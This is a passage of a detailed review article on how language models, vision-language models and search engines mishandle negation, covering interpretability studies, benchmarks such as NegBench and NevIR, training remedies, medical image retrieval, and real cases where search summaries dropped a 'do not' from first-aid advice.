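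The shortcut seems to develop early in pre-training, when a model learns to predict large amounts of text. In published copies of OLMo-2 saved during training, accuracy on negated prompts dropped steeply at first, then rose and levelled off near 50%. A model that guessed would have stayed near 50% throughout. The early drop suggests that OLMo-2 learned to associate words such as "fly" and "bird" before it learned to override that association when a prompt was negated. Zhou and colleagues tracked the accuracy of these copies, not the heads, so the date when the heads formed is an inference. All six models had only been pre-trained, so their errors can't have come from later training to follow instructions or from the habits of the crowd workers who wrote the inference datasets.

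Experiments with forbidden words also point to competition inside the model, though not always in the same layers. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that early layers suppressed a word the model was told not to mention, while some middle-layer heads amplified it. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), the forbidden word emerged only in layers 22 to 27. The model in that study attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of its failures and in 93% of its successes, which is a reason not to rely on attention patterns alone. Disabling heads, as Zhou and colleagues did, gives better evidence because it tests whether the answer changes.

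### How a chatbot gets from "Madrid" to "Paris"

Yoon and colleagues, whose benchmark includes "What is not the capital of Spain?", also examined the internals of four open models. Unlike Zhou and colleagues' models, these had been trained to follow instructions. They mainly analyzed Gemma 3 12B, on questions where it had successfully changed its answer.

The researchers first traced how information from "not" reached the last token. They replaced the information passed between particular words with that from the ordinary question, then measured how far the model's preference moved back towards the original answer. It moved 1.3% of the way when they replaced what passed directly from "not" to the last token, 15.1% when they replaced what passed from "not" to words such as "the capital of", and 21.9% when they replaced what passed from those words to the last token. As in Zhou and colleagues'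 experiments, the negation affected the answer mainly through other words in the prompt.

Negation changed the model's activations at the last token in a similar way whatever the question was about. The researchers subtracted the activations for each ordinary question from those for its negated version, and called the average difference the negation direction. The differences for individual questions had a mean cosine similarity of 0.85 to the negation direction, where 1 means exactly the same direction. Subtracting the negation direction at a single layer restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

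The negation then has three effects in later layers:

- Some heads take less information from "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid". In successful cases, one head's attention to such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%.
- Other heads pay more attention to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city.
- Certain neurons raise the scores of the model's favourite cities, such as "Paris".

Resetting just five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the ordinary question restored the original answer in 56.3% of cases. Doubling those neurons' response to the negation instead lowered the alternative's log-probability by 1.1 and the original answer's by 8.3, so the alternative became more likely relative to the original answer mainly because the original answer became much less likely.

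The same changes occur, but more weakly, when the model wrongly repeats "Madrid". In those cases, the same head's attention to words like "Spain" fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. When the researchers artificially strengthened the response to negation for 606 repeated answers, the repetition rate fell from 100% to 57.6%.

This fits Yoon and colleagues' view that suppression is often too weak to overturn confident answers, but one of their tests leaves that view uncertain. They measured how strongly words such as "Spain" supported the original answer. In all four models, they found no sign that this support was stronger when the model failed than when it succeeded.

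Subtracting the negation direction also had a larger effect in some models than in others. At the layers where the researchers compared its effects, it raised the share of original answers from 13.8% to 40.1% in Gemma 3 4B, but only from 1.1% to 11.6% in Qwen3.5 9B. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share barely changed from 19.6%. The choice of layer partly explains this. When the researchers subtracted the direction at an earlier layer, and on factual questions only, Llama's preference moved about a fifth of the way back to the original answer.

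The evidence for a shared direction is stronger in translation. Nguyen and colleagues computed a direction from 150 pairs of sentences and added it to the model's activations at every token of a new sentence. In Gemma 3 4B, adding the direction negated 98% of translations of affirmative English sentences, and subtracting it removed the negation from 88% of translations of negated sentences. A direction computed from English also worked on French, Vietnamese and Chinese. The method worked in Llama and Qwen models too, perhaps because it changes the activations at every token instead of only the last one.

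The direction seems to represent more than the word "not". In one case, subtracting it changed "Colleagues rarely order takeout" to "Colleagues often order takeout". These experiments show that the direction can control a translation, but they don't show how a model uses it to choose a different answer.

### Comparing the two explanations

Both studies find that information about "not" passes through other words and reaches the last token in the middle layers. Both also find that models raise the scores of alternatives (construction) and lower the score of the excluded answer (suppression), but they disagree about which matters more. Zhou and colleagues emphasise construction and attribute errors to separate heads that counteract it, while Yoon and colleagues emphasise suppression and attribute errors to its weakness and the model's bias towards certain answers.

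The prompts probably explain some of the difference. Something that is not a gas at room temperature is a solid or a liquid, so "not a gas" is easy to represent as a category. "Not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands of cities with little else in common, and a model can do well by making "Madrid" less likely and naming any other city. *Can We Prepare to Negate?* describes a psychological theory that draws a similar distinction for human readers. In this theory, people go straight from "not open" to "closed", but must first imagine a red dress to understand "The dress was not red", because the sentence does not specify the actual colour.

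Prompts are unlikely to be the whole explanation, because "not an amphibian" also leaves many possibilities and the two studies used different methods. Their models were also trained differently. Both studies examined Llama 3.1 8B, but Zhou and colleagues used the version that was only pre-trained, while Yoon and colleagues used the instruction-tuned version. Running both sets of prompts through both versions would help separate the effects of prompts and training.

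The explanations for the errors can also both be true. In the invented example, "bird" beats "dog" by one point after the negated prompt. If shortcut heads had added two points to "bird", disabling them would make "dog" win. Doubling the effect of the negation, from four points to eight, would also make "dog" win. Fixing the error one way therefore doesn't rule out the other explanation. Disabling later heads while a model answers Yoon and colleagues' questions would show whether shortcut heads contribute to those errors too.

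*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) also traces negation to a few middle-layer heads, in an older and much smaller model. It adds little, because its score appears to treat "not" making the affirmative answer less likely as a failure, when that is usually the right response.

None of these mechanisms has been shown inside the strongest closed models, because the experiments require access to a model's internal numbers, which outside researchers don't have. Yoon and colleagues examined only the answers of GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. Zhou and colleagues used models with about 7 billion parameters and measured their scores for the next token, so the models couldn't reason in writing first.

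### Training a stronger correction

If the response to negation has the right direction but too little force, training could strengthen it. Yoon and colleagues propose a method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT), which demands a larger correction when the model was more confident in its original answer. It sets target logits for the negated question by exaggerating the change that the negation already causes:

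target = original + β × (negated − original)

Suppose the logits for the ordinary question are 10 for "Madrid" and 6 for "Paris", and the negation changes them to 8 and 7, so "Madrid" still ranks first. ALiT raises β from 1 until another answer leads by as much as "Madrid" originally did, here four points. That happens at β = 2.67, where "Madrid" has 4.67 and "Paris" 8.67. If "Madrid" had started at 14 and the negation had caused the same change, β would have to be 5.33. ALiT then trains the model to match the target and penalizes changes to its predictions on ordinary questions.

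The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on about 15,000 question pairs from one of their six datasets. On new questions from that dataset, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. The table gives results on the other five datasets and includes three standard training methods for comparison. Diversity is lower when a model gives the same answer to many different questions. General ability is the average score on four tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and following instructions.

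| Training | Answer changed | New answer of the right type | Diversity | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 96.6% | 80.1% | 78.0% |
| ALiT | 85.0% | 97.6% | 76.3% | 77.7% |
| Penalise the original answer | 89.4% | 57.7% | 84.5% | 78.0% |
| Imitate a given alternative | 86.5% | 99.1% | 39.1% | 77.0% |
| Prefer the alternative to the original | 99.2% | 52.6% | 83.7% | 77.4% |

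The other methods changed slightly more answers, but two of them often led to answers of the wrong type, as if the model had replied "bicycle" to the question about Spain, and imitation taught the model to rely on a few stock answers. When the original answer was also the model's top answer, imitation lowered the share of changed answers from 34.2% to 18.8%, while ALiT raised it to 40.2%.

ALiT's share was 67.1% when the two answers differed. This figure and the previous one are both below its overall results of 85.0% and 96.6%, which is impossible if the questions are weighted the same way in all the figures. Yoon and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

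ALiT could make a model worse at questions like "Isn't Madrid the capital of Spain?", where the user wants confirmation, because it trains the model to move away from its first answer whenever it receives a negation. The researchers did not measure this effect, and the general tests would probably not detect it, so a developer who adopts ALiT should also test ordinary uses of "isn't" and "doesn't".

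### How people process "not good"

Both studies compare models with people, but neither tested people on its prompts. Yoon and colleagues draw on classical theories in which people first represent the affirmative content and then use it to work out what to exclude. On this view, knowing that Madrid is the capital should help a person avoid naming it. The models, however, are more likely to repeat "Madrid" when they are more confident in it.

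One of the brain studies that Zhou and colleagues cite in support of construction fits suppression better. In *Negation mitigates rather than inverts the neural representations of adjectives* (2024), Zuanazzi, Ripollés and colleagues had 78 people read phrases such as "not good" and move a cursor to the matching point on a scale from "bad" to "good". About half a second after the adjective appeared, the cursor drifted towards "good". From 700 milliseconds it moved towards "bad", but on average it did not go as far as it did for "bad". A second group of 55 people, who received no feedback on their ratings, moved the cursor in the same way.

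The researchers also recorded magnetic signals from the brain. The signals for a negated adjective resembled a weaker version of those for the adjective alone, and did not turn into those for its opposite. Coopmans, Mai and Martin (2024) point out in *"Not" in the brain and behavior* that some of this resemblance may come from participants seeing the same adjective in both cases. Even so, the signals differed depending on whether "not" came before the adjective, so the negation affected how the brain processed it.

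An older experiment is a closer parallel to the "bird" error. *Dogs Cannot Bark* describes how Fischler and colleagues gave people less than a second to judge sentences such as "A robin is not a tree", which is true, and "A robin is not a bird", which is false. They measured the N400, a brain response that is larger when a word fits poorly with the preceding words. It was larger for "tree" than for "bird", so at that moment it reflected how closely the words were associated rather than whether the sentence was true. The shortcut heads likewise favour "bird" after "fly" whether or not the prompt contains a negation.

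But few people would say that a robin is not a tree. Nieuwland and Kuperberg used more natural sentences, such as "Traveling in Baghdad isn't very safe because of the war". Yoon and colleagues cite this work as evidence that people can take a negation into account while still forming the meaning of a sentence, without completing an affirmative version first. *Mental simulation of the factual and the illusory in negation processing* describes the timing as "a vigorously debated issue". The contrast between people and models therefore depends partly on which theory of human reading is right, and on whether the people and the models were given equally natural sentences and equal time to process them.

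## Image and document search that returns what was excluded

Someone who searches a photo library for "a street without cars" may get pictures full of traffic. Many search systems rely on embeddings, which are lists of numbers. A text encoder computes one for the query, an image encoder computes one for every picture, and the system returns the pictures whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. OpenAI's CLIP is the best-known model that pairs encoders this way. Developers also use its similarity scores to judge generated images, so ignored negation can affect reward models too.

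The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length 1, a program multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to show the problem. In this invented example, the first number stands for "street" and the second for "cars":

| Query | Similarity to busy street (0.6, 0.8) | Similarity to empty street (1, 0) |
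|---|---|---|
| "a street with cars" (0.6, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| "a street without cars" (0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 | 0.80 |
| A better vector for the second query (0.8, −0.6) | 0.00 | 0.80 |

Adding "without" to the query raises the empty street's score and lowers the busy street's. But the busy street still ranks higher, just as "bird" can still rank above "dog" after "cannot fly".

### Why captions teach little about absence

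CLIP learned from pictures and their captions on the internet. Each training step takes a batch of these pairs and trains CLIP to rate each picture as more similar to its own caption than to the others. Captions seldom mention what a picture doesn't show. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) add in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that even when a caption like "a dog not on the grass" does appear, the same batch rarely contains "a dog on the grass". CLIP can therefore match most pairs correctly by treating a caption as a bag of words. Some captions may even teach CLIP to associate "no dogs" with pictures of dogs, because a picture captioned "no dogs allowed" probably shows a sign with a dog on it.

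CLIP's text encoder registers negation. Sammani and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's internal activations, and by the fourth layer it distinguished captions from their negated versions with at least 99% accuracy. But the encoder's final vectors for a sentence and its negation are still close together, as *Not Just What's There* (2026) shows with pairs such as "there is a woman" and its opposite.

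### NegBench

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, measured the problem with NegBench, a set of 79,000 examples covering photographs, video and medical images. For its retrieval task, they added a negation to a picture's caption, naming an absent object that often appears in similar scenes, and the system had to find the picture. CLIP placed the right photograph in its top five for 54.8% of the original captions and 48.0% of the negated ones.

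The drop is small because the rest of the caption still describes the picture, so a model can often find the picture while ignoring the negation. Such clues help less in the multiple-choice task, where the model receives a picture and has to pick the true description from four that differ in what they affirm or deny, such as "This image includes A but not B". Guessing would score 25%, and most models did little better. The best result was CLIP's 39% on one set of photographs, and models with up to seven times as many parameters did no better.

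On another set of photographs, CLIP scored 82% when the right answer was affirmative and 3% when it was purely negative. A score so far below chance suggests that CLIP was ignoring "not". If a picture shows a dog and no cat, the right answer is "This image does not include a cat", but a model that ignores "not" will pick "This image does not include a dog" because the picture shows a dog.

Two medical models classified chest X-rays, first by choosing between two conditions and then by choosing between "shows Lung Opacity" and "does not show Lung Opacity". Accuracy fell on the second task by 15.8% for BioMedCLIP and 33.2% for CONCH. The CONCH result is less informative because that model is designed for pathology slides, not X-rays.

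Alhamoud and colleagues then tried more training, using negated captions for about 10 million pictures. A language model wrote the captions, and an object detector checked that the objects named as absent were not in the pictures. The table shows CLIP's results on the first set of photographs.

| Extra training | Original captions, top five | Negated captions, top five | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
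| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Ordinary captions | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| Negated captions | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Negated captions and multiple-choice questions | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

Training on negated captions raised retrieval scores on queries with negation by 9.8 points, but training on ordinary captions raised them by 6.5, so most of the gain came from the extra training rather than the negation. The negated captions nearly closed the gap between queries with and without negation, from 6.8 points to 0.7. Adding multiple-choice questions to the training further improved the multiple-choice score but made retrieval worse.

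Sammani and colleagues object that the retrieval task counts only one picture per caption as correct, although many may fit "The kitchen is clean and empty, with no person in sight". They had a vision-language model check whether the top result matched the rest of the query and, if so, whether it lacked the excluded object. The top result passed both checks for 40.3% of queries with the original CLIP and 43.8% with the version trained on Alhamoud and colleagues' data, a much smaller improvement than under the original scoring.

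Only 6.9% of CLIP's top results matched the rest of the query but contained the excluded object. More than half didn't match the rest of the query. Many of the successes may also have had little to do with the negation, since most pictures of a skateboarder contain no handbag. The multiple-choice results are therefore better evidence that CLIP ignores "not".

### Models that answer questions about pictures

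CLIP computes the query's vector without access to the picture, so a single vector must represent everything the query includes and excludes. A generative vision-language model instead processes the picture and the question together and writes an answer.

*NegVQA* (Zhang, Su et al., 2025) tested 20 generative models on 7,379 two-choice questions. GPT-4o negated existing questions, turning "Who wrote this book?" into "Who did not write this book?", so that the wrong answer became the right one. Accuracy was on average 29.7 points lower on the negated questions than on the originals. The best model, Qwen2-VL-72B, fell from 92.2% to 72.7%. The researchers answered 100 of the negated questions themselves and got 89 right. They attributed their errors to a lack of specialist knowledge and to faulty questions, not to the negation.

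If Qwen2-VL-72B had ignored every negation, it would have scored 7.8%, because it would have missed every question it had previously answered correctly. Under the two-skill formula from the text experiments, its score of 72.7% means it registered the negation about 77% of the time. That is far better than CLIP's 3%, although the tests differ.

Zhang and colleagues also report "a hint" of a U-shaped relation between model size and accuracy. In two families, Cambrian and VILA, accuracy on negated questions fell and then rose as the models grew. They explain this the same way as the U-shape on text. But they tested 20 models from seven families, so each family has only about three sizes, which is barely enough to show a U-shape.

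The prompt also told the models to reply directly with a letter, so they could not write out their reasoning first. Later evidence shows no such dip. Gemma 3 improved with each increase in size on both sets of picture questions in Yoon and colleagues' benchmark.

### Document search

Document search fails in the same way, sometimes with more serious consequences. *NevIR* (Weller, Lawrie and Van Durme, 2023) shows a Google Search result for what to do when someone has a seizure, which advised holding the person down and putting something in their mouth. Google had taken the list from a hospital web page about what not to do and left out the "do not".

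Their benchmark, NevIR, contains 2,556 pairs of passages that differ in a negation. In one pair, the first passage states that steel replaced nickel in coins "except in the United States and Canada", and the second has "throughout the United States, Canada, and elsewhere in the Americas" instead. Each passage has its own query, and scoring works as it did for the chlorophyll queries, so guessing would score 25%. Three people who each judged ten pairs made no mistakes.

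No model that represents each text as a single vector scored above 12%. These models gave the two passages nearly identical vectors, so they usually ranked the same passage first for both queries. Cross-encoders, which process the query and a passage together, did better, and the largest scored 50.6%.

van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the test with newer models. OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, which produces one vector per text, scored 22.6%, still below chance. The best single-vector model, GritLM, scored 39.0%. Chatbot-type models that received both passages and put them in order did best. GPT-4o scored 70.1%, and o3-mini, which reasons before answering, scored 77.3%.

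A large model is too slow to process millions of documents, so search engines typically use vectors to select a shortlist and a stronger model to reorder it. This approach may work for NevIR's passages, because two passages with nearly identical vectors will probably both make the shortlist. It is riskier for a query such as "What other flowers besides tulips grow in the Netherlands?", because the vector search may fill the shortlist with pages about tulips.

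Petcu and colleagues tested whether some kinds of negation are harder than others. They had GPT-4o-mini write about 3,000 sets of two queries and two passages, covering every type in their taxonomy. "Besides" and "other than" were generally harder than all the other types, and the differences were significant. Single-vector models mostly did poorly on every type, while cross-encoders and most large language models did well. But when people checked a sample, they judged only 71% to 77% of the passages relevant to the right query, so some of the apparent errors may come from faulty test items.

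Existing benchmarks cover few of these types. Petcu and colleagues classified over 81% of ExcluIR, a benchmark of queries like the one about tulips, as exclusions. The negations in NevIR are mostly plain "not", negative prefixes and suffixes, and words such as "refuse". This difference may explain why training on one benchmark often doesn't help with the other. Of the four models that van den Elsen and colleagues trained, only the cross-encoder improved on the benchmark it had not trained on.

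### What training on negation costs

Training on negation can also make ordinary search worse. Petcu and colleagues trained several models on a mixture of their own data and NevIR's, then tested them on MS MARCO, a large collection of real search queries that contains little negation. They measured the mean reciprocal rank. A query scores 1 if the first relevant document is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, and so on down to 1/10 for tenth, and zero if it is lower.

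After 20 passes through the training data, a single-vector model called multi-qa-mpnet ranked 55% of NevIR pairs correctly, compared with 11% in Weller and colleagues' original test. But its mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO fell from 0.35 after one pass through NevIR's data alone to 0.01, which means the right document rarely appeared in the first ten results. The score of ColBERT, which keeps a separate vector for each word fragment, fell less, from 0.37 after the first pass to 0.31, but it ranked only 44% of the NevIR pairs correctly.

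Van den Elsen and colleagues found that the trained multi-qa-mpnet model no longer matched exact terms reliably. For a query about one person, it could rank documents about other well-known people higher. Stopping the training earlier reduced the damage. Choosing the version with the best average of the two measures lowered the NevIR score only from 50.1% to 48.9% and raised the MS MARCO score from 0.06 to 0.20. That is still well below 0.35, so developers who train search models on negation should also test them on ordinary queries.

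### Training with multiple-choice questions

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Bi-MCQ*, argue that the usual training objective is part of the problem. "There is no pneumonia" is true of most chest X-rays, so a model learns little from being rewarded for matching that statement to one of them. They instead train the model to choose the correct description of an X-ray from affirmative, negative and mixed statements, and to choose the correct X-ray for a given description. The model also compares the whole image with individual words, and the whole description with regions of the image.

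Researchers trained three medical models on one collection of X-rays and tested them on that collection and three others. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen image that fits the prompt scores higher than one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Before this training, a model called KAD had an AUC of 0.788 for "There is [disease]" and 0.242 for "There is no [disease]". Ignoring "no" completely would have made the second figure 1 − 0.788 = 0.212, so KAD ignored it almost entirely.

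For CARZero, a stronger model, training raised the AUC on negative prompts from 0.429 to 0.836. On the other three collections, its AUC after training was between 0.811 and 0.896. Training barely helped a third model, MedKLIP, on PadChest, a Spanish collection, where the AUC rose from 0.480 to 0.490.

Simply reversing the results of a search for "There is pneumonia" would have achieved most of CARZero's gain, since it puts the images least likely to show pneumonia first. The AUC for finding healthy images then equals the AUC for the positive prompt, which was 0.811 before any training. On CheXpert, another of the collections, reversing the results would give 0.923, higher than the trained model's 0.896.

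### Turning a negation into positive evidence

Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, apply the same idea to longer queries without retraining CLIP. A small program splits "a kitchen with no toaster" into "a kitchen" and "toaster". CLIP scores a picture against each separately, and evidence of a toaster lowers the picture's total:

score = A + 0.3 × (c − e) × g

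A is the similarity to "a kitchen", e is the similarity to "a photo of a toaster", and c is a reference level that separates weak evidence from strong. The factor g, between 0 and 1, shrinks the correction when the picture is a poor match for "a kitchen". In the invented street example, the busy street has A = 0.6 and e = 0.8, and the empty street has A = 1 and e = 0. With c = 0.4 and g = 1, the busy street scores 0.48 and the empty street 1.12, so the empty street now correctly ranks first.

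If the query is just "no toaster", nothing remains to match, so the score is 2c − e, which is highest for pictures with the least evidence of a toaster.

On NegBench's multiple-choice questions about the first set of photographs, this raised CLIP's accuracy from 39.3% to 70.3%. Accuracy reached 78.7% when the method also compared the four answer options, but a search engine has no options to compare. In retrieval, the right photograph came first for 33.3% of negated captions, up from 25.0%. Most of this gain came from deleting the negated phrase and combining the rankings from two wordings of the query. Penalising pictures that contained the excluded object added only 1.5 points. Like the original retrieval results, this suggests that a system can do well on the task without excluding anything.

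Retrieval with this method takes 1.7 times as long as with plain CLIP. The method depends on recognising objects, so it can't reliably handle "a fruit not in a bowl": detecting a fruit and a bowl doesn't show whether the fruit is in the bowl. It may also treat a small or half-hidden toaster as absent because the evidence for it is weak.

*E-SENS* (Kim, Myung and Han, 2026) uses a similar subtraction for documents. It extracts the excluded concept from the query and lowers the score of documents that resemble that concept. A stronger penalty removes more unwanted documents but also some wanted ones.

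Sammani and colleagues instead change the query's representation by pushing CLIP's activations in a direction that represents negation. They computed this direction from 4,000 captions and their negated versions. On 900 short queries, the top image was correct 54.3% of the time with this method, compared with 44.9% for plain CLIP and 53.1% for the version trained on Alhamoud and colleagues' millions of captions.

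### Tests on medical images

None of these three methods was tested on medical images in the published experiments. Kim and Lee's method, by contrast, was tested only on chest X-rays, as were two other remedies from 2026.

Abbasi, Taghipour and Beheshti (2026), in *NAST*, compared pairs of phrases with the same clinical meaning, such as "No pneumonia is seen" and "Aerated alveoli are seen". All seven medical models they tested did worse with the negated wording. To address this, they concentrated training on the layers that contribute most to processing negation. The training also covers location and severity, as in "no large pleural effusion". They report that it helps models distinguish affirmative from negated statements without reducing general performance.

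In *CXR-Retrieve*, Erez, Kimhi and colleagues (2026) trained a model for searches such as "atelectasis and no pneumonia", where atelectasis is a partial collapse of the lung. Training raised the share of the top five X-rays that satisfied the whole query from 20.0% to 42.0%. Better handling of "no" explains little of this gain, because even before training only 2.7% of the results showed both conditions. Most of the wrong results lacked a confirmed case of the condition the user wanted.

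The phrase "and no pneumonia" seems to have disrupted the search for atelectasis. When a query named only one condition, 50.0% of the original model's top five results showed that condition. A radiologist might therefore get better results by searching for atelectasis alone and discarding the images with pneumonia by hand.

Programs extracted many of the labels in these tests from written radiology reports, so a program that misread "no pneumonia" would have mislabelled the image. Erez and colleagues' main test also counts a condition as absent whenever the report doesn't confirm it, and 81% of the labels in their data are blank. Abbasi and colleagues guarded against such errors by also testing their method on a smaller set of X-rays labelled by experts, where it still improved results.

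## Prohibitions that come out as instructions or permissions

Weller and colleagues introduced their search benchmark with seizure advice that appeared at the top of Google's results for "had a seizure now what" in October 2021. Besides restraining the person and putting something in their mouth, it recommended giving CPR or mouth-to-mouth breathing during the seizure and offering food or water until the person was alert again, according to PhoneArena's *10-year old girl might have died had she followed Alexa's recommendation*. The four instructions came from a University of Utah page that listed them under a "do not" heading, which Google left out.

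### A heading that governs a list

The heading applied to the whole list, just as "no" covers all three symptoms in "No fever, chills or cough". Google's software copied each line correctly but dropped the heading, which reversed the meaning of all four lines. The lines contain 43 words, so losing the two-word heading gives a word error rate of only 2/45, or about 4%.

PhoneArena prints "DO NOT" before every action when it quotes the original page. But the capitalized verbs in "DO NOT Hold" and "DO NOT Administer" suggest that the actions were list items under a single "DO NOT" heading. If so, the software had to drop the words only once, rather than four times.

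The summary contained one clue that something was wrong, a note in brackets after the advice to put something in the person's mouth that this could injure the teeth or jaw. A calm reader might have wondered why anyone would recommend it, but someone whose relative was convulsing might not have.

*First Aid for Seizures*, a page by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, warns against the same four actions under the heading "What to avoid". Each line also starts with "Don't", so a program that copies a single line copies its negation too.

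The prohibition was lost for the person searching, because the "do not" never reached them. Google's software may have received the heading and ignored it, or it may have split the page into pieces and processed the list alone. Google says on a help page that it picks these summaries, called featured snippets, by how well they answer the question and how helpful they are, but it does not publish the exact method.

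The Verge's *Alexa told a child to do potentially lethal ‘challenge’* (2021) confirms that the seizure summary appeared in October and that the same search produced no summary on 28 December. The article quotes no explanation from Google.

The article's main subject is a similar error. A ten-year-old girl asked Amazon's voice assistant Alexa for a challenge, and it suggested plugging a phone charger halfway into a wall socket and touching a penny to the exposed prongs. Alexa had taken the description from an article that warned against the challenge, but it read out only the part that described what to do. The lost warning was in the surrounding text and may not have depended on a "not". Amazon said that it had fixed the error.

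### How often first-aid summaries omit a "do not"

In *Dr. Google's Advice on First Aid*, Birkun and Gautam evaluated Google's answers to ten queries about bleeding, chest pain, choking, stopped breathing and seizures. They ran the searches in December 2022 and January 2023 and found 27 different answers that addressed the question. Eighteen of these contained advice potentially harmful or unsuitable for an untrained person.

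The researchers did not count reversals, so that figure is not a reversal rate. Their examples include home remedies for chest pain and tourniquets for bleeding, which are bad advice for an untrained helper whether or not a negation was lost.

Their checklist for seizures better shows what happens to prohibitions. "Do not restrain the person" appeared in full in three of the six source pages but only one of the six answers. "Do not force anything between the person's teeth" appeared in five pages and one answer. Together, the two prohibitions went from eight appearances to two, while the other ten instructions on the checklist went from 24 to 12. Six pages are too few to show that prohibitions are especially likely to be omitted, and the instruction to call for help if needed had a larger drop than either prohibition, from six pages to no answers.

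Most of these omissions are also less dangerous than the 2021 error. An answer that never mentions restraint leaves the reader uninformed. A summary reverses the advice only when it keeps the action and drops the "do not".

Google also places AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above many search results. A language model that rewords a page could keep the meaning of a heading that a program copying lines would drop, but it could also lose a negation. Search Engine Journal reports that when the Guardian criticised the health advice in these summaries, Google replied that their accuracy was "on a par" with features such as featured snippets. That comparison is not very reassuring, given the results for featured snippets. Google added that it takes action when an overview misinterprets a page or misses context.

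### Four ways of putting a dilemma

A prohibition can also reach a model intact and still lead to an answer that appears to approve the forbidden act. To measure this, Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he has just worked in a store that would be easy to rob. Each model received one of four proposals and had to agree or disagree:

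- Affirmative: he should rob the store.
- Simple negation: he should not rob the store.
- Compound affirmative: he should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- Compound negation: he should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

The first two form a minimal pair. The compound proposals also mention the daughter and swap "even if" for "if", so different answers to them may have little to do with negation.

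To compare the answers, Elkins and Chun put them on one scale:

a = d ⊕ neg

Here d is 1 if the model agrees and 0 if it disagrees, and neg is 1 for the two negated proposals and 0 for the others. ⊕ means "exclusive or", which gives 1 when exactly one value is 1. So a is 1 if the model agrees that he should rob the store or disagrees that he should not. Elkins and Chun call a the "proxy endorsement" of the act.

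They asked for each answer 30 times, for a total of about 27,000 decisions. The table shows the share that counted as endorsing the act.

| Proposal | Four small open models | Eight US commercial models | Four Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| Simple negation | 77% | 34% | 21% |
| Compound affirmative | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| Compound negation | 100% | 57% | 44% |

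The Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) is the gap between the highest and lowest of these shares:

NSI = max(P) − min(P)

P is the share of answers that endorse the act under a given proposal. An index of 0 means the wording made no difference, and 1 means it reversed the verdict completely. For the combined results of the small open models, the index is 100% − 24%, or 0.76. It is 0.53 with only the first two proposals, which isolate the effect of "not".

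Individual commercial models varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had an index of 0.71, higher than one of the small open models, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash had 0.18. Larger models tended to score lower, but the link was weak. The smallest models ran in compressed form on local machines, which may have affected their answers. Reasoning made a clearer difference. The version of xAI's Grok 4.1 that reasons before answering scored 0.20, and the version that doesn't scored 0.47. All of these models have newer successors.

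A low index doesn't prove good judgement. A model that answered at random would agree with each proposal half the time, so P would be 50% throughout and the index would be close to zero.

### Whether "disagree" means "do it"

One objection to the 77% figure is that people can reject a prohibition without recommending the act. Someone who disagrees with "You should not take the train" may think only that the train is one acceptable option. "You should" and "you should not" are contraries, since both are false if the act is merely permitted.

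Elkins and Chun accept the point and treat their figures as upper limits on real endorsement. They reply that it makes no practical difference here, because almost none of the responses took the middle position, that the act is permitted but not required. Two people read 198 of the responses, including the reasons given, and sorted them by the view expressed. They found only one response that took the middle position.

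The reply answers the objection as stated, but the same 198 responses show a bigger problem. The formula counted 102 of them as endorsements, but the human readers rejected 39 of those. In 25 of the 39, the model gave reasons against the act. For example, a model would disagree with "he should not rob the store" and then explain why robbery is wrong.

One possible reason is that the prompt never defined what the model was agreeing or disagreeing with. A model shown a proposal about robbery might answer "disagree" to mean that it disapproves of robbery. The results for the US commercial models fit this explanation. They disagreed with "should not rob" 98% of the time, which the formula counts as near-unanimous support for robbery. Yet they always agreed that he should not save his daughter if that meant robbing the store, which seems inconsistent with supporting robbery. The models also had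 to give a decision before their reasons, so those that didn't reason beforehand had no chance to notice a mistake.

When people coded a sample of the responses, weighted to represent all of them, 34% actually endorsed the act under the affirmative proposal, 26% under simple negation and 42% under compound negation. Simple negation slightly lowered endorsement overall. Under the negated proposals, actual endorsement was between 32% and 36% in all three groups of models, so the figures of 77% and 100% greatly overstate how extreme the small open models were.

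Elkins and Chun think that the models respond to words such as "rob" without fully processing the "not". On average, the small open models agreed with 24% of the affirmative proposals and 23% of the simple negations, which could mean that they ignored the "not" or that they tended to disagree with whatever they were shown. Results on two of the dilemmas don't fit the first explanation. On the robbery, the small models agreed with "should" 52% of the time and never with "should not", but the two figures would have been about the same if they had ignored the "not".

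The other dilemma concerns a soldier ordered to fire on a building that shelters probable terrorists and probable civilians. The small models' proxy endorsement was 100% for both "should fire" and "should not fire". Under Elkins and Chun's formula, a model gets both scores by agreeing that the soldier should fire and disagreeing that he should not. Those answers are consistent, and they show that the models did not ignore the negation, though Elkins and Chun take the scores as a sign that they did.

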